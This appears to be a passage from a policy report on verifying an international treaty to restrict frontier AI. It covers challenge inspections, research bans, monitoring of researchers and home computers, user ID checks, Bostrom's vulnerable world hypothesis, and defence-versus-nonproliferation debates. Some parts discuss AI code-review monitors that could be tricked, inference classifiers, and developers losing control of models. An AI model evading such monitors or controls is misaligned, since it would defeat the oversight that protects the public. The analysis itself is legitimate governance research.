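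A country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council agreed, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year. But because the council acts only by consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Blocking one would still arouse suspicion, and the other side could treat it as a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.

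A large AI project usually involves many people, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting the electricians and builders who work on data centres. The organisers of a secret project would choose fewer people and watch them closely, and they will need fewer still as AI takes over more of the research.

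Better algorithms would make hidden sites more dangerous. If compute needs keep falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today will take about 10^23 in two years. Sixteen H100s could train it in just over five months without breaking any of the draft's rules on where chips must be. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms.

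## When would researchers and ordinary people have to be monitored?

At level 5, officials monitor people. The narrow form covers specialists who could make AI training cheaper or more powerful, and the widest form covers anyone who owns a computer. Scher and colleagues want the narrow form largely because they hope to avoid the widest one.

One RTX 5090 gaming card, running at 40% of its peak rate for a year, does about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or one four-hundredth of the draft treaty's 10^24 FLOP limit. If compute needs keep falling threefold a year, then in about five and a half years a year's run on one card could match what a 10^24 FLOP run achieves today, and inspecting data centres would no longer be enough. The card's small memory would make such a run awkward.

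Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut compute needs 7.2-fold by itself, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A method unrelated to deep learning might need little compute from the start, and inspectors would get no warning.

### What the draft treaty would forbid

The draft treaty would restrict four kinds of research: better or cheaper ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored sites, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. Its technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which scientists could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" research, which they would have to stop. The prohibition would also cover funding, teaching and publishing. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis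 or self-driving cars, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

That last condition would cause many disputes. A technique that halves the cost of training a model to read X-rays may also halve the cost of training a general-purpose one, and the person who invents it may not know whether it does. Scher and colleagues leave the technical body to settle such cases and move the boundaries as the field changes.

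The closest American precedent is the "born secret" doctrine, which since 1946 has treated information about nuclear weapons design as classified from the moment anyone thinks of it. Whether the doctrine is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on AI papers would face the same free-speech objection, and it would start much later in the technology's development, when thousands of companies already use the published methods.

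### How many specialists are there?

Scher and colleagues give several counts, which differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief in the field; the head of an Amazon AI laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models name 2,708 people; some companies publish no list |
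| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance estimates |
| Employees of the main chip companies | About 1 million | Headcounts at ten companies add up to 896,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | 8 million users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face; 4.8 million students of one online course |

The number of people who would have to be monitored depends on what the treaty bans. A rule about training methods might require monitoring several thousand people, while a rule about chip design would also affect hardware companies. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring chip manufacturers rather than their staff, since nobody can make an advanced chip alone. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people would be monitored overall.

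A list of current employees would also go out of date quickly. The draft would let officials track where former researchers work, and a ban would put many researchers out of a job. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre founded in 1994 paid its nuclear scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. AI researchers earn far more than those scientists did, so a similar programme would cost more per person, though still very little compared with a large data centre.

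### Could limits on chips do the job instead?

If every new algorithm required enormous experiments, a government could control research by controlling chips, without monitoring researchers. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, checked how far this would have worked in the past. He catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. For each improvement, he added up the compute used to train every model in the original research paper and recorded the total speed of the chips.

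About half of the 36 improvements would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s. A cap on total compute at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model that took roughly 10^21 FLOP, would also have allowed about half. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight older chips. A single H100 at 40% of its peak rate could do that much computing in about 28 hours. Nine of the improvements needed almost no compute because they reorganised a calculation without changing its result, though some of these needed many chips for a short test.

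The draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring, which is twice Barnett's cap. A limit on chips would therefore still allow a lot of private research. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, concludes that such limits need to be combined with other measures, including laws.

His figures could be too high or too low. Published papers rarely mention the experiments that failed, so each invention probably took more computing power than he estimates. But researchers with few chips would use them more carefully and look for ideas that take little computing power to test. The study leaves out secret methods at companies such as OpenAI, and everything developers do after pre-training. The hardware used for these inventions has roughly doubled in speed each year, and if that continues, the median invention will take about 1,000 H100s in 2028. A cap on chips would then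 slow research more than it would have in the past.

Counting inventions also gives a minor speed-up the same weight as the transformer. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* measures the inventions' effects instead, and attributes 91% of the efficiency gains at a scale of 2 × 10^23 FLOP to two changes. Developers moved from an older design called the LSTM to transformers, and they found a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also finds that the most important innovations in DeepSeek-V3 work best at scale.

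The transformer took little compute to invent, but it needed large training runs to show most of its value. A small group working in secret could therefore discover the next such idea with a few chips. But the group would have trouble confirming that the idea works at scale, and more trouble exploiting it, without a large cluster that inspectors would probably know about. Research restrictions would have to deal mainly with discovery, which limits on chips do least to prevent.

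### From whistleblowers to sealed offices

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to detect forbidden research or make it less likely. Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with hidden data centres and excellent security. An established developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, has the skills to break the rules but generally obeys the law. Rogue academics and other researchers with few resources might carry on out of conviction, and would make progress slowly or through a new approach.

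| What the methods target | Number | Highest priority | Lowest priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | AI systems that review code | Controlled workplaces |
| Chips already under monitoring | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods | Letting chips run only approved models |
| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing AI that can do AI research | Securing today's algorithms and data |

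Scher set the priorities by informally weighing drawbacks, including lost privacy, against benefits. He ranks whistleblowers first among methods for finding covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. A secret state laboratory would never pay a penalty, so the treaty's members would have to fund the reward. They could also offer asylum to the informant's family. Scher and colleagues warn that some governments would see cash rewards as paying their citizens to betray them.

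Investigators could also interview known researchers, with someone from each researcher's own country present to prevent mistreatment. Scher includes lie detectors, which the CIA and the National Security Agency use on all their staff, but ranks them seventh of the eight methods because scientists have not established that they work.

Inside a declared organisation, an AI system would read the code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only suspected violations to inspectors. The inspectors would need proof that it had seen everything and that nobody had tricked it. Full-time auditors could work on the premises, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A stricter regime would use software on work computers to record what employees do. The strictest would have researchers work in secure rooms like those governments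 use for classified documents, without their own phones, while inspectors checked door records and network traffic for signs of a secret second job.

These workplace methods work best on law-abiding developers, so they would mostly catch accidents and quiet rule-bending. That is still useful when the boundary of the ban is unclear. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective methods against a covert project. But he thinks spies would find AI research harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because researchers need so few chips.

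To stop a covert project from using a large monitored cluster, inspectors would review the code of each training run there for unpublished methods. Finding one would suggest illegal research. This check relies on the project needing a large cluster, and it requires no information about anyone's private life.

Scher warns that governments could use some of these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate science, and that well-meaning officials could do damage by applying them badly. He considers whistleblower schemes minimally invasive. They do collect little data, but researchers would be uncomfortable discussing their ideas openly if any colleague could earn a fortune by reporting them.

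The ban's largest effect might be deterrence. Most researchers want a legal career, and investors would leave a field where they could go to prison. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, an estimate he calls speculative. For a field of 5,000 technical staff, that would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 people. Some of them could be very good, but they would be scattered, short of chips and unable to discuss their results openly.

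### When AI systems do the research

All this depends on expertise being rare. Today a research project usually needs both skilled people and compute. Once AI systems can do the work, compute will be enough, and a secret project will have few employees who might inform on it or give themselves away in an interview. Anthropic estimates that AI has nearly doubled its research speed, which suggests that the need for skilled people is already falling. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty comes into force.

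Inspectors would then have to monitor inference as well as training. They could apply classifiers to everything that users type and models produce, or allow chips to run only models from an approved list. Companies already scan conversations for prohibited uses, and Scher thinks they could easily scan for AI research too. Proving to a foreign inspector that the scan covers every chip would be much harder.

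He points out that people have fewer moral and legal objections to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring scientists. This is true of a model working alone on a company's servers, but most prompts come from people, and a classifier that looks for forbidden research has to process every prompt, including a student's homework on neural networks. A rule aimed at AI systems would in practice extend monitoring from thousands of specialists to hundreds of millions of customers, even if a human inspector read only the flagged conversations.

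Scher would prefer to keep AI systems from becoming capable of such research. One of his examples is a rule capping code at 5% of a model's training data. Today's leading models presumably already exceed that limit, so the rule would come too late for them.

### The checks that AI companies already make

AI companies have started to check who their users are, for reasons that include fraud, child protection and hacking. Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese-language article from June 2026, describes how this spread at OpenAI. In April 2025 the company began requiring organisations to verify themselves with a physical identity document before their software could use its most advanced models. Each document could be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is a minor from the account's age,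 hours of activity, patterns of use and the age the user gave. Adults wrongly classified as minors can lift the restrictions with a selfie or an identity document. By mid-June, at least one ordinary ChatGPT user had posted a screenshot of a request for both a selfie and an identity document.

Anthropic introduced identity checks on its chatbot Claude for a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Persona, the company that runs the checks, also verifies ages for ChatGPT. A privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 allows Anthropic to request a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of the user's facial geometry. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that this applies to a small group of flagged users,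 who can use the check to appeal. Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, describes broader use, with requests possible when users try to use "certain capabilities" or during routine checks. Persona holds the images, Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, and either company may have to hand them over if it receives a valid legal demand. Older monitoring systems can help show whether such records stay confined to their first purpose.

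Companies also use identity to decide what a model will do for each person. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access, using the example of a user who asks for working code to exploit a publicly known software flaw. At the default level, the system flags the chat or the model refuses. A security professional whom OpenAI has vetted gets the code, but the model still won't run it against a live website. A more permissive model will run it, but is open only to approved users under stronger verification and monitoring.

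This is a kind of licence for users. It has an advantage over refusing everyone, because defenders need to test the same flaws that attackers exploit. It is also much milder than anything a treaty would require, since a company makes the checks, most users never see one, and anyone who objects can leave. Some people who commented on the ChatGPT screenshot said they would switch to models on their own computers. Open-weight models are about half a year behind in cyber capabilities, so the passport check holds back only hackers who are unwilling to wait that long.

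Legislators could require every provider to check its users, so that people could not avoid the checks by switching providers. They have begun with children, through a set of new state laws that McConvey (2026) reports on in *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. But a law that binds companies does not affect a model that someone has already downloaded. To control the use of that model, officials would have to know what people do on their own machines.

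### Bostrom's panopticon

The best-known description of monitoring everyone is the "High-tech Panopticon" in Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. The name comes from an 18th-century prison design in which a guard could see every cell. Each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. People may take it off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

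If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", a large office complex open day and night. A "freedom officer" there watches and listens, and can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Someone who ignores repeated warnings may face arrest. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, and both software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Encryption would not protect people, because the cameras would record whatever they typed and read. Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian name on purpose.

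He says that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of its GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, but he does not estimate what the system would have cost in 2019. For the 7.7 billion people then alive, $140 each comes to about $1.08 trillion, which was slightly over 1% of world output at market exchange rates and under 1% after adjusting for price differences between countries. Staffing would probably fit within the budget. If the software flagged each person once a month and an officer spent five minutes on each case, the stations would need about 4.3 million full-time officers. At $30,000 a year each, their pay would take about $17 of the $140.

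Bostrom thinks monitoring researchers and ordinary people may be necessary if somebody discovers a technology so destructive and easy to use that a few determined people could devastate civilisation. He defines this as killing at least 15% of humanity or halving world output for more than a decade. The materials would also have to be too common to lock away, and some people would have to be willing to act despite any threat of punishment. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, which would be over 7,700 people worldwide. The police would then have to stop each of them while they were still preparing.

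Bostrom was describing what a general ability to survive such inventions would require, though many readers take him to be recommending the panopticon. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell covered his TED talk about the paper in an article titled *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. The article states that he argued in favour of mass surveillance, then quotes his correction that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

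The text supports Bostrom. He leaves open whether any such technology exists and offers no overall judgement on whether more surveillance would be good. He says almost nothing about its dangers because he considers them well known, not because he thinks them small. His practical suggestions are much more modest, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and better tracking of their equipment. In another note, he mentions a version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags.

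Bostrom calls the protection that surveillance offers "a considerable reason" in its favour, with a strength roughly proportional to the chance that his hypothesis is true. Someone who thinks that chance is high and isn't much worried about the abuse of power could understandably misread his argument as a recommendation. He also discusses building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but warns that this could make totalitarianism easier.

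### Watching home computers

AI would meet Bostrom's condition if a model on an ordinary computer could help one person kill millions and no defence could stop the attack. Officials could not detect such a model from outside the owner's home, because a gaming card draws about as much power as a small electric heater, and playing a game or editing a film could explain that use. Officials would need either monitoring software on every capable machine, which a skilled owner would try to remove, or cameras that watch the owner.

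Scher and colleagues reject monitoring consumer computers. They doubt that anyone could do it, and they call it "certainly not morally desirable" whether or not it would work. Their case for restricting research is therefore partly about protecting everyone else's privacy. Officials would monitor a few tens of thousands of specialists to keep home computers from eventually becoming dangerous.

The restriction could help even if it worked imperfectly. If it slowed the yearly fall in compute needs from threefold to 1.5-fold, it would be about 15 years, instead of five and a half, before a single gaming card could do the equivalent of today's 10^24 FLOP run. People could use the extra years to build defences or to make AI safe enough to lift the ban. But they would lose some freedom of research, and nobody can say in advance whether the delay would be long enough.

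It would also do nothing about a dangerous model that people can already run at home. Scher and colleagues accept that if developers train a model that can cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments will have to control inference too, with more invasive measures than those in the draft. This is one of their main reasons for wanting development to stop before anyone trains such a model.

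## Which level of control does each threat require?

A model that could cause a catastrophe and runs on a home computer is the hardest case for any regime. Other threats are easier to contain, because only a few organisations could cause them or because they require a large data centre. A government that wants to monitor as few people as possible therefore has to start with a particular threat and look for the lowest level of control that would stop it.

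### Seven facts about a threat

The number of parties a regime has to watch depends on how much a dangerous capability costs and how many actors are able and willing to use it. At most a few dozen organisations could carry out a training run that takes 29,000 chips, while millions of people could mount an attack that takes one gaming graphics card. The harm from a single successful attempt determines how many the regime can let through. Strong defences make more attempts fail, and a long warning time gives people a chance to build those defences.

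The other two facts are whether the danger lies in training the model or in running it, and whether its weights are already public. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the largest open models at about a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could hold such a model, and the draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 unmonitored.

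Barnett also sorts the ways governments could lose control of AI by how hard they are to reverse. He rates the spread of chips as difficult to undo, and the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible. A developer can't prove to a rival that it has deleted such a model, because ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many machines. Officials who set a compute threshold too high can correct the mistake by lowering it later, but only if nobody has trained a dangerous model in the meantime.

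### Bostrom's urn

Much of this thinking comes from Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one.

More exactly, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing crimes that almost everyone condemns. Governments also can't reliably solve global problems together. And people's motives vary so much that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

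Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, according to why the disaster happens.

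| Type | Bostrom's example | Why disaster follows | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes": anyone can build a bomb from common materials | Many people have the means, and a few want to use them | Policing that stops individuals in advance |
| 2a | "Safe first strike": whoever attacks first wins | A few powerful states have a strong reason to attack | Enforceable agreements between states |
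| 2b | "Worse global warming": a far more sensitive climate | Very many people gain from a slightly harmful act | Global rules that each state enforces at home |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment destroys the planet | Nobody foresees the danger | Caution by everyone able to run the experiment |

AI could fit several of these types. A model that helps one person make a pathogen would create a type 1 vulnerability, and a race between governments for military superiority would be closer to type 2a. A developer losing control of a model it believed to be safe would be an example of type 0. Monitoring every citizen might help with the pathogen, but it would do nothing about the race, because the racing governments would be the ones doing the monitoring.

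A race can also lead to an accident. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because the scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. Bostrom imagines that the wartime physicists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to be sure. They might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. AI companies that worry about both their own models and their rivals' are in a similar position.

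The harm per attack matters as much as how easy the attack is. Bostrom describes a world where five semi-skilled people could build one small, bulky nuclear device with a year's work. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

#### Is the world getting more vulnerable?

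The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive over time. In a 2018 reply, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing this trend, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, who looked for such a trend and found no strong one. Hanson also warns that lawmakers tend to make bad law when they reason from extreme cases, and that extreme scenarios can count against strong government as well as for it.

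This is a good reason not to assume a steady trend towards disaster. It is weaker evidence that no black ball exists, since nobody could have predicted nuclear weapons from the record of bombings in 1930. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's view the "Friendly World Hypothesis" and treats the two as ends of a range. He adds that physics alone doesn't determine where the world lies in that range. For example, whether a pathogen can start a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems, so vaccination can make the world less vulnerable.

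### How many attempts must a regime block?

Suppose that *N* actors have a dangerous capability, and that *q* is the chance that any one of them tries to cause a catastrophe in a given period and would succeed if nobody intervened. Without a regime, the expected number of catastrophes is *N* × *q*. If the regime blocks a share *b* of the attempts, the number falls to *N* × *q* × (1 − *b*). To keep it below a tolerated risk *ε*, the regime needs:

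*b* ≥ 1 − *ε* ÷ (*N* × *q*)

If the tolerated risk is 1% and ten well-funded groups each have a 10% chance of trying and succeeding, *N* × *q* is 1 and the regime has to block 99% of attempts. If instead a million people each have a 0.01% chance, *N* × *q* is 100 and the regime has to block 99.99%. The share of attempts it can miss is 100 times smaller, even though each person is a thousand times less dangerous than each group.

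A regime that monitors individuals would also have to watch a million people to find about 100 who pose a threat. A screening system that wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent would produce about 10,000 false suspects, or 100 for every real one. This is a large part of why control becomes much more invasive as a capability spreads.

This very simple model assumes that each actor makes at most one attempt, that the attempts are independent, and that the regime is equally likely to block each one. In practice, the most skilled attackers are probably the hardest to catch, and someone who fails may try again. The formula also treats the expected number of catastrophes as a probability, which is accurate enough when the number is small. Nobody has measured *N* or *q* for any AI threat, so the percentages illustrate how the requirement changes and are not forecasts. The choice of period also matters,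 since a risk of 1% a year adds up to about 40% over 50 years.

If the result is zero or less, the regime doesn't need to block anything. Ten groups with a 0.1% chance each would already be within the 1% limit.

Defences greatly lower the blocking requirement. If they stop 99% of the attacks that get past the regime, the requirement for the million people falls from 99.99% to 99%. Reducing the number of people who want to cause a catastrophe helps less. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes to do this by limiting totalitarian regimes and ideologies, which he believes radicalise many of these people. That seems worthwhile for other reasons, but halving the number of people would only lower the requirement from 99.99% to 99.98%.

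Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Nobody knows, even to within several orders of magnitude, how many willing attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning four orders of magnitude, halving the number of attackers moves only 0.3 orders of magnitude along that scale, so it removes about 7.5% of the risk. Bostrom himself estimates a reduction of 5% or 10%.

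### How long does a compute threshold last?

The number of capable actors grows as training gets cheaper. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor *r* each year, the time it takes to fall from one amount to another is:

years = log(compute needed now ÷ compute needed later) ÷ log(*r*)

The draft treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires no approval below 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 FLOP in about 4.2 years (log(100) ÷ log(3)). Sixteen H100s could then do the training in about 15 days.

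The threefold figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training. Most newer estimates are higher. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) gives a best guess of about tenfold a year once later stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Scher's *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* uses models from 2023 to 2025 and finds a 16-fold to 60-fold fall, depending on how he averages the data. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a lower figure, about 1.6-fold, if the data and model size stay the same.

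| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the figure | Time from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP | Time until one gaming card could do the run in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 9.8 years | 12.7 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 years | 5.5 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50-fold | Epoch AI, top of the 80% range | 1.2 years | 1.5 years |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach leaves out better training data, which Ho thinks explains much of the progress. Scher measures how quickly latecomers catch up, including by training on the output of stronger models. His measure is the most relevant to nonproliferation, since a latecomer can use any available shortcut, but it is shaky. Commenters objected that developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks, which exaggerates the fall. One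 of them, taking Scher's data at face value, still predicted a fall of more than tenfold over the following year. Scher himself expects a 20-fold fall, with a range from twofold to 200-fold.

Small groups may benefit less than these averages suggest, because switching to transformers saves more compute in larger runs. Ho reports that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found a modern transformer to be 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design in runs of 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A ban on frontier training would probably also slow the fall in required compute, because nobody would be producing stronger models for others to learn from. Even so, if a treaty's limits assume a threefold fall and the actual fall is tenfold, its members will have to lower those limits, or watch much smaller clusters, in half the expected time.

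Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of running a finished model to reach a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a fall of five- to tenfold. These costs fall partly because chips improve and companies compete on price. Neither changes the number of operations in a training run, so the 13-fold figure doesn't belong in the formula above. Lower running costs do, however, let more people afford to use a dangerous model heavily once they have it.

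### The lag of open-weight models

Most people who want a dangerous model will never train one, but they can wait for somebody to publish one. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. In hacking, the lag in October was 6 to 7 months. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests are probably a better guide to real ability, since developers can't train on questions they haven't seen.

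A regime that covers only closed models therefore gives the public between four and ten months of warning. An American ban on publishing weights would do little to lengthen that warning, because the leading open-weight model in Epoch AI's October comparison, GLM-5.3, came from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### Matching threats to levels

The table gives the lowest level of control that looks sufficient for each of several threats, assuming officials do their work well. The matches are rough judgements.

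| Threat | Who could cause it | Where the danger lies | Lowest level that might suffice | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident at a known developer | About a dozen companies | Training and internal use | 1, with level 2 to check the size of runs | Careless developers abroad |
| Race between rival states | A few governments | Training | 4, using chip records from level 3 | Hidden sites; much cheaper training |
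| Theft of a closed model | Foreign spies, criminals and insiders | Running | 1, through security rules before the theft | One successful theft |
| Hacking with a closed model | Many customers | Running | 1, if providers must check users | An equally good open model, within months |
| Hacking with an open-weight model | Anyone with enough chips | Running | 5 in its widest form | Skilled users who avoid monitoring |
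| Pathogen made with an open-weight model | A few among millions of users | Running, then laboratory work | 5 in its widest form, unless controls on biological materials work | Laboratories outside those controls |
| Discovery of a much cheaper training method | Thousands of researchers | Research | 5 in its narrow form | Secret work; AI systems that do research |
| Seizure of power with AI | The few who control the best models | Running | 4, if the inspectors are independent | Inspectors who answer to those they inspect |

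The two hacking threats may involve the same ability, but publishing the weights raises the required level of control from the lowest to the highest, because officials can no longer check users through the provider.

The pathogen is different because an attacker also needs biological materials and equipment. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that does it. Officials could then leave ordinary AI users alone. This works only while the materials or equipment being controlled stay hard to get, and someone attacking computers over the internet may not need anything scarce.

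### Would defences work better?

Several scholars think governments should put most of their effort into defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that restricting development becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper recommends adaptation alongside restrictions, to reduce the harm a given capability does once it has spread.

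*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) argues that a government can keep track of the strongest models by watching the largest computing clusters. If it wants to keep a fixed ability out of reach, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it has to monitor smaller and smaller machines, because that ability needs less computing power over time. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

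Toner would use the time between a capability's first appearance and its general spread, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare. Governments could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines that work against many pathogens, and help power and water companies improve their security. She supports keeping new models private for a while because this lengthens the buffer, but she objects to trying to hold a capability back indefinitely.

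The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more hostile to nonproliferation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that nonproliferation is infeasible to enforce and makes society more fragile. If most applications rely on a few approved models, a flaw in one model affects every application built on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines running Microsoft Windows. And if officials rely on keeping models scarce, one leak can catch everybody unprepared. They add that only researchers at the approved companies would have the deep access that safety research needs.

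Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), points out that automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download them, and they became standard tools for defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. This precedent is encouraging, but it applies less well to AI agents that can carry out attacks as well as find flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk and that restricting access might help in the short run, but they think it would gain a few months at most, which governments should use to strengthen defences.

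Scher and colleagues reply that defence will sometimes be too slow or impossible. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may always favour the attacker. In computer security, defenders might eventually win, but attackers could first have a period when they can break into systems that haven't been patched. Superintelligent AI might also invent weapons that nobody has prepared for. Scher and colleagues consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

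The point about timing is easier to test than that last prediction. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, and manufacturers needed much longer to make enough for the world. A lag of four to ten months would be too short to repeat that work for a new pathogen. It might be long enough to patch widely used software, though probably not to replace old equipment in every hospital. Work on defences that take years has to begin before anyone has built the dangerous model, so it requires forecasts as well as a delay. Toner lists better forecasting as another way to lengthen the buffer, and says she doesn't like society's chances if several threats arrive at once.

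The two sides also partly address different threats. Toner's argument is about people misusing AI. She expressly excludes loss of control, where she is much less confident that adaptation would help. Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty mainly to prevent loss of control. Someone could consistently accept Toner's case against monitoring home computers and still support inspections of the largest training runs.

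#### A mixture of strategies

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend different measures for different actors. For rival great powers they propose deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, the others would sabotage its project, starting with covert cyberattacks and possibly escalating to strikes on data centres. They think this situation already exists, and that states could make it more stable by agreeing on how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them.

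Deterrence could replace some inspection, since a government might be satisfied with the power to stop a project it detects. But the government would still have to detect the project in time, which gets harder as the computing cluster needed for dangerous AI shrinks, and a strike on a data centre could start a war. Deterrence also fails against the people Bostrom worries about, who would act even if they were certain to be caught.

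Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose nonproliferation to counter terrorists. Governments would track AI chips and stop smuggling, developers would protect their weights, and AI companies would detect and block malicious users. The third part of the strategy is competitiveness, which includes making more AI chips at home so that a conflict over Taiwan would not cut off the supply.

Toner thinks several of these measures are promising, but for a different purpose. She argues that export controls can't stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement, but can limit how many parties build the huge clusters that frontier training needs. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chip tracking as a measure against terrorists, but if Toner is right, it would be more useful against the states they want to deter.

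## Did controls on presses, typewriters and copiers work?

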